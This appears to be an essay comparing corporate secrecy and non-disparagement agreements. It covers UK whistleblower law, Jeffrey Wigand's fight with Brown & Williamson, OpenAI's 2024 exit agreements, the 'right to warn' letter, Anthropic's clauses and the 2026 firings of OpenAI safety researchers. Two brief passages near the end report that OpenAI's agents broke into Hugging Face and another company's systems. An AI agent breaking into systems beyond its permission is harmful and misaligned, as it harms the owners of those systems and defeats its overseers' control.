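Part of the clause was void from the start because Section 43J of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 cancels any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would prevent the worker from making a protected disclosure. Section 43J applies to both employment contracts and exit agreements, and the courts have let former workers bring claims over retaliation that happened after they left.

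To qualify, a worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing or danger. The list includes crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and danger to anyone's health or safety, in Britain or abroad. The danger doesn't have to involve breaking the law, so British law could protect a researcher who reports some lawful but dangerous conduct, while most American statutes would not.

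The Act is less clear about a danger that may never materialise. It applies where health or safety is "likely" to be endangered, and in Kraus v Penna an appeal tribunal read "likely" to mean more probable than not. A researcher who sees a 5% chance that a model will cause a disaster might fail that test. The researcher could answer that a 5% chance of disaster is already a danger. That seems right, but a judge might not accept it.

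The Act also makes it easier to go to the employer, a suitable regulator or a member of parliament than to the press. A worker who talks to a journalist must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and be behaving reasonably in the circumstances. Normally they must also have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator first, unless they have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The Act relaxes these conditions when the wrongdoing or danger is exceptionally serious.

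Liguori's interviews show how hard these rules are to apply. She told Ette Media that Google's own staff and an outside consultancy had warned the company that the Israeli contract could facilitate human rights violations. That is a factual claim about a possible danger to people, and she says she had already tried to persuade executives, so it might well be protected. (Google has said that the contract isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work.) In the same interview she said that Google disgusted her. That opinion conveys no information about wrongdoing, so section 43J probably wouldn't protect it. If the clause is otherwise valid, the remark could have breached her contract even if her claim about the warnings was protected.

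Someone reading the contract wouldn't learn this from the clause, because section 43J cancels part of its effect but leaves its wording unchanged. The Act also sets no fine for writing a clause that is too broad, whereas the American securities regulator can fine an employer whose contract discourages reports to it. A British employer can therefore ask for more silence than the law allows, and if an employee challenges the clause, the employer usually loses only the part it was never entitled to.

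## What changed after each practice became public

A company can release one critic from a contract and keep using the same contract with everyone else. Tobacco companies more or less did that with Jeffrey Wigand. OpenAI released most of its former staff within a week, but it kept other powers over them.

### How Wigand got free

Brown & Williamson's severance payments to Wigand ended in March 1995, so the company had no money left to withhold when he gave CBS his interview that August. It still had the lifelong secrecy agreement he had signed to get the payments.

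CBS was the first to hold back because of that agreement. On 12 November 1995, according to History on Trial, a Lehigh University website, Mike Wallace told viewers of 60 Minutes that the programme could not broadcast an interview with a tobacco insider. The network feared a suit for tortious interference, a claim against an outsider who induces someone to break a contract. Truth is a defence to libel, but it might not have protected CBS here, because Brown & Williamson would have complained that the network got Wigand to break his promise. The more damaging his true account was, the larger the loss the company could claim.

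Wallace later explained, in the transcript printed in the Congressional Record, that CBS's management had worried about a multibillion-dollar suit. They had reason to worry, because Philip Morris had sued ABC for $10 billion over a report that it "spiked" cigarettes with nicotine, and ABC had settled. CBS had also paid Wigand as a consultant on an earlier story, $12,000 by Brown & Williamson's count, which a jury might have taken for an inducement. The network's owners were selling it to Westinghouse at the time, and some critics suspected they didn't want a lawsuit to spoil the sale. The promise Wigand had made in 1993 to keep his family's health cover was now keeping CBS from broadcasting his interview, even though CBS had made no such promise to Brown & Williamson.

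After someone leaked Wigand's name, Brown & Williamson sued him. The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* reports that the company accused him of breaking an agreement not to divulge "competitively sensitive" information, and that a Kentucky judge ordered him to keep quiet. Mississippi was suing 13 tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, and its attorney general, Michael Moore, had subpoenaed Wigand. A Mississippi judge ruled that the Kentucky court had no jurisdiction there. In late November, Wigand gave sworn pretrial testimony in Pascagoula, Mississippi, on the same day that Kentucky's Court of Appeals upheld the order. Brown & Williamson said he faced a contempt hearing in Kentucky on 26 January.

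His information became public long before he was free to speak. The Mississippi judge had sealed the deposition, but someone leaked it to the Wall Street Journal, which published it on 26 January 1996, the day set for the contempt hearing. CBS showed part of its interview that evening and the rest on 4 February. Wallace said a lawsuit was still possible, but the Journal had now printed many of the same charges, and CBS would mostly be repeating them.

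Brown & Williamson's lawyers responded with a 500-page dossier accusing Wigand of many offenses, including wife-beating and a false claim for $95.20 of dry cleaning. The Journal investigated and found scanty or contradictory evidence for many of the serious charges, a conclusion the company's lawyer called "dead wrong". Brenner reported that the Justice Department began investigating the company and its publicist, John Scanlon, for possible intimidation of a witness. Brenner also found Wigand hiding in a Louisville hotel under another name. CBS had agreed to cover his costs in the lawsuit because the leak had exposed him before he was ready. Brown & Williamson then cited that agreement as proof that CBS could not report on him fairly.

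The states eventually freed Wigand to speak. His lawyer, Richard Scruggs, was also Mississippi's lead lawyer in its tobacco suit, as the Los Angeles Times noted, so the states had good reason to look after him. PBS Frontline calls Wigand's deposition the single most important evidence to emerge from within the industry. In June 1997 the companies were finishing a $368.5 billion settlement with the attorneys general of nearly 40 states. Time reported that one of the last obstacles was the states' demand that the industry stop pursuing Wigand. The companies gave in on 20 June, which left him free to make whatever public statements he wanted, 19 months after Wallace's announcement and more than three and a half years after he signed the second agreement.

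The settlement needed an act of Congress, which never passed. Even so, Brown & Williamson doesn't seem to have tried to silence Wigand again. It had little left to protect, because anyone could read his main accusations in the newspaper.

### What the tobacco companies changed for everyone else

The tobacco companies agreed to release Wigand from his agreement in a deal that named him. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Brown & Williamson released anyone else or rewrote the agreements it gave to other departing staff.

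The closest thing to a general change came from Liggett, the smallest of the big cigarette makers. The New York Times (1997) reported that in March 1997 Liggett settled with 22 states, admitted that smoking causes cancer and agreed to let its employees testify freely. In the *Attorneys General Settlement Agreement* (1997), Liggett waived its confidentiality agreements "to the extent such confidentiality agreements would restrict testimony" and promised to help the states find former employees. The Washington State Attorney General's Office (1997) said the settlement would give the public information it had a right to know.

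Under the waiver, a former Liggett chemist could tell the states' lawyers what she had seen in the laboratory, in an interview, a deposition or a trial. If she then told a reporter the same thing, Liggett could argue that the waiver didn't cover it. Liggett agreed to the waiver because it wanted to get out of the states' lawsuits and had to provide evidence against its larger rivals to do so, not because it had decided that its contracts were unfair.

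The larger companies settled with 46 states in November 1998, this time without needing Congress. Section III(q) of the *Master Settlement Agreement*, titled "Prohibition on Agreements to Suppress Research", forbids a manufacturer to enter into any "contract, combination or conspiracy with any other Tobacco Product Manufacturer" that limits competition in information about health hazards, or suppresses research into smoking and health or into new products.

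The section covers only agreements between tobacco manufacturers, so it doesn't reach a secrecy agreement between a departing scientist and an employer. Its wording comes from antitrust law, and it was a response to an old complaint that the companies had agreed not to compete on safety. It would forbid a pact between Brown & Williamson and Philip Morris to silence any scientist who worked on safer cigarettes, but it would not apply if each company silenced its own scientists without consulting the other, even if their contracts were identical.

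The rest of section III also does little for employees. The companies had to encourage staff to suggest ways of reducing youth smoking, but this requirement did not give staff permission to talk to newspapers.

The settlement did make insiders' silence less valuable to the companies, because it required them to post the documents they had produced in the states' lawsuits on public websites and keep them there until 2010. But the companies could still withhold trade secrets and legally privileged documents. Readers also often need an insider to explain what a memo means, which is why CBS had hired Wigand in 1994.

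### OpenAI's six days

OpenAI began to retreat on Saturday 18 May 2024, the day after Vox published Kelsey Piper's first report. In the apology quoted by Pixel Envy, which he posted that day, Sam Altman promised not to take vested equity from people who refused to sign. He did not release those who had already signed, but wrote that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him and the company would fix it. Former employees who had signed would therefore have had to ask OpenAI's chief executive before they could criticise the company.

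Piper published the documents on Wednesday 22 May. The next day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing most past employees from the non-disparagement clause, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. OpenAI repeated the promise about vested units in its message to former staff, and said it would also remove the clause from its standard exit papers. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

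Within six days, OpenAI dropped its lifelong ban on criticism for most of the people who had signed it. Signers had risked losing their vested equity, which was most people's largest asset, if they broke the ban.

OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to disparage the employee. This has some logic, since a person who negotiated for the company's silence may want to keep it, and OpenAI could not fairly cancel both promises without asking. But it could have let each of them choose. The people most able to bargain for a mutual promise were probably senior, and they may well have known the most. Outsiders can't tell how many mutual agreements there were, because secrecy terms may have covered them.

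A few former employees said publicly that they had received the message. Sceptics on the forum LessWrong pointed out that OpenAI could have left out people it found troublesome, who would then not have been free to complain. That is possible, though it would have been reckless in a week when former staff were leaking company documents to a reporter.

The message's legal effect depends on whether it released former staff, as OpenAI's public statement put it, or only promised not to enforce the clause, as press accounts describe it. A release would end the obligation, while a promise would leave the clause in place, and OpenAI might try to enforce it later. Some critics argued that neither would bind OpenAI because the former staff had given nothing in return, but a written release needs no new consideration under California's Civil Code. A promise alone, like Google's assurance, would mainly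 protect people who had already relied on it.

Neither version changed OpenAI's control over tender offers. The company promised equal access in June 2024 but kept the power to exclude critics. It seems to have continued letting former staff sell. CNBC reported that a large sale in the autumn of 2025 was open to current and former employees who had held their equity for more than two years. That doesn't settle whether a particular critic could be excluded from a later sale.

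If the clause had been holding people back, criticism should have increased after the company released former staff from it on 23 May. Gizmodo described former staff as speaking out en masse, though some had started before the release. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced on 22 May that she had quit, and criticised the company's accountability and transparency. The brief that twelve former employees filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 is better evidence that the clause had kept people quiet, because people who had left over several years could take part by then. But they might have spoken anyway, since a court filing on a matter of public interest was one of the safer ways to do it.

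### The "right to warn" letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* came out on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the release. Six of its thirteen signatories signed anonymously, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes a New York Times report in which members of the group accused OpenAI of putting profits and growth first and using hardball tactics to stop workers from voicing concerns.

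The headline pointed to a real weakness in the letter, which described no particular incident and so left readers to take its warnings largely on trust. One likely reason is that confidentiality agreements still bound OpenAI's former staff after the release.

The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
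2. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would support open criticism by current and former staff, provided they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

OpenAI had already done most of what the first item calls for. The wording about vested benefits goes further than a promise not to cancel units, because a company that excluded a critic from a tender offer would also be interfering with a vested benefit.

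Companies had much more reason to resist the last item, because an employee would decide when other methods had failed, and if she was wrong, nobody could make the information secret again. The signatories answered that a company could avoid such disclosures by building a reporting process good enough that employees didn't need to bypass it. That seems fair for a company whose board and regulators would act on a warning. It is less convincing where the conduct is legal and the board approves of it, because even an excellent process may then lead to no action.

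### Anthropic's admission

Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and had a reputation for caution, was the next company to change its terms. At the end of June 2024, a LessWrong user wrote that he was confident, based on private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee money to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. He added that he knew of no threat to vested equity like OpenAI's.

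Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the forum within days. He said Anthropic had never tied such promises to vested equity, but had routinely put non-disparagement clauses into severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States. The company had come to think that this conflicted with its mission, he said, and had been removing the clauses since 1 June. Anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised concerns about safety at the company.

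On this account, Anthropic's practice was more like offering Dana $30,000 than threatening to take away her units. But the public heard no more from the people who accepted than from those who had signed at OpenAI.

Anthropic's concession was also narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI gave up one-sided non-disparagement clauses regardless of subject, while Anthropic promised only not to enforce existing ones against people raising safety concerns. A former employee who criticized Anthropic's managers for reasons unrelated to safety couldn't be sure the promise applied. Because criticism of management and safety concerns often overlap, a careful former employee might still have consulted a lawyer before speaking.

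### What staff can say in 2026

In October 2024 both companies put some of this into published policies. OpenAI released a policy on raising concerns that recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. Anthropic wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, that its non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses exist. A company can revise its own policy at any time, and Anthropic has revised that document several times. Google has done less. It has dropped the restriction on former employees from new contracts but not yet from old ones. California has partly met the letter's request for an anonymous channel through SB 53, which requires the largest developers to have an internal one.

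No leading developer appears to have accepted the letter's request about publishing confidential information, and OpenAI was still far from doing so in the autumn of 2026. Around 1 October it dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, some of it reportedly about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Korbak says he had been the company's technical contact for an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

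The three posted a letter to OpenAI's leadership on X on 8 October. They disputed their dismissals and warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The statement said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

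Whether the dismissals were justified depends on what the employees shared. If they shared evidence of a danger that their managers were ignoring, the case is much like those the 2024 signatories had in mind when they asked for a way to take concerns to an independent organisation. If they shared a plan of the company's computer systems, it might have helped an attacker, and most employers would have dismissed them. The law probably offers them little help in either case. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

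The episode does show a change since 2024. The three criticised OpenAI publicly about a week after losing their jobs, and none of these reports mentions any threat to their vested equity. Under the old papers, they could have lost their units for such a letter. But researchers still at OpenAI will have noticed that three colleagues lost their salaries, and presumably any unvested equity.

### Why OpenAI gave way so much faster

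OpenAI took six days to release most of its former staff from their obligations to stay silent, while the tobacco industry took 19 months to release Wigand. Wigand's release was better protected, because the states were still negotiating with the companies and would have noticed at once if Brown & Williamson had sued him again. Nobody in particular is responsible for holding OpenAI to its promise, and it could put a ban on criticism into future employees' contracts, subject to whatever the law then allows.

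OpenAI may have acted faster because reporters had its documents. Altman apologised before Vox had published any of them, so their publication can't explain his apology, although he may have guessed what Piper had. Publication fits the company's next step better. For five days OpenAI offered to help former staff who asked, and the day after the documents appeared it released nearly everyone. But leaked documents don't always have this effect. After the Journal published Wigand's deposition, CBS broadcast its interview with him within nine days, but Brown & Williamson kept fighting him for another 17 months.

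The two companies had very different amounts to lose. The 1997 settlement would have cost the tobacco industry $368.5 billion over 25 years. If Wigand's evidence raised the expected bill by only 0.1%, it cost the industry about $368 million, or about 600 times the value of his severance. Brown & Williamson would have paid only part of that, but it still had good financial reasons to keep him quiet for as long as it could.

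OpenAI faced lawsuits too. In May 2024 The New York Times was suing it over copyright and Musk was suing it over its nonprofit mission, and the former employees' brief later supported Musk on an important question. Their silence therefore had some legal value. But nobody was claiming that OpenAI's products had killed hundreds of thousands of people a year, and no former researcher's testimony was likely to cost it nearly as much as Wigand's cost the cigarette makers.

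OpenAI also gave up little by making the concession. It didn't have to pay anyone, because the units already belonged to the people who had earned them, and it kept its confidentiality agreements and its discretion over tender offers. It lost only a clause that most courts would probably have refused to enforce. This helps explain why OpenAI could give way, but not the timing. It would have given up just as little in 2019, or in the month after Jason Kwon's team noticed the problem, but it made the concession only when the public found out.

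The remaining explanation is competition for staff. Everyone at OpenAI who held units had signed the same kind of contract, so they learned from Piper's report that their own savings could be at risk. She wrote that it caused an uproar inside the company. OpenAI's researchers could easily get jobs elsewhere, and recruits could compare offers. If Dana thought there was a 5% chance of losing $2 million of units after she left, she would value them at $100,000 less than equivalent equity at a rival without that risk. Brown & Williamson didn't face this pressure, because other companies were not competing for its chemists and few of those chemists had a severance package like Wigand's.

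According to McCandlish, Anthropic began removing its clauses on 1 June 2024, about a week after OpenAI's release and a month before the accusation on LessWrong. Nobody had published Anthropic's agreements, and it had not threatened anyone's equity. It was enough that its staff and potential recruits had started asking what they might have to sign. Anthropic may also have acted on principle, as it said, but that doesn't explain the timing, since it held the same principles in May.

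Google is a partial counterexample because it competes just as hard for researchers but kept a lifelong clause in its contracts for more than two years after OpenAI dropped its own. Staff apparently paid little attention to the clause until October 2026, and Google started making concessions within weeks. Competition for staff probably pushes companies to change a term only when staff know about it and dislike it.

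Staff pressure therefore seems the best explanation for OpenAI's hurry, and giving in was easy because the company had little to lose. The documents probably made the release broader. It is hard to tell how much each contributed, because the leaks, the uproar and the apology all happened in the same week.

### Whether the exposure led to new laws

Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey spoke about Wigand in the Senate three days after the 60 Minutes broadcast. In a letter to two colleagues, he complained that the industry's legal tactics had suppressed vital health information, and that the lawsuit against ABC and the cancelled CBS interview had sent "a chilling message to the media". He asked for hearings on tobacco and mentioned at least 42 bills already before Congress. Lautenberg treated Wigand as a source of information about cigarettes, and neither his speech nor his letter proposed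 any limit on what a company can put in a severance or secrecy agreement.

In 2007, Wigand testified at a House subcommittee hearing on whether the law protected whistleblowers in private companies. The subcommittee's chair, Lynn Woolsey, introduced a bill that year to strengthen those protections, but it did not pass.

The link between publicity and change is closer in OpenAI's case, at least in Washington. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about the company's agreements in August 2024 and introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act nine months later. He said then that too many people working in AI felt unable to speak up, and his office's announcement blamed restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements. The order of events supports this explanation for the bill, although a sponsor's explanation can be self-serving.

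California's rules are harder to attribute to the exposure. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, an AI safety bill that already included whistleblower protections, in February 2024, three months before Piper's first report. The governor vetoed it that September, but Wiener brought the protections back in SB 53, which passed in 2025. The scandal may have won the protections some votes, and Daniel Kokotajlo was among the former OpenAI employees who publicly supported SB 1047. But Wiener would probably have proposed something similar even if OpenAI's exit papers had never become public.

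More recently, legislators have responded to what a former employee said. In September 2026, a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic and posted a resignation letter on X that drew more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the letter with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one safety bill. That may overstate the letter's influence, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer and many people in Washington were already alarmed.
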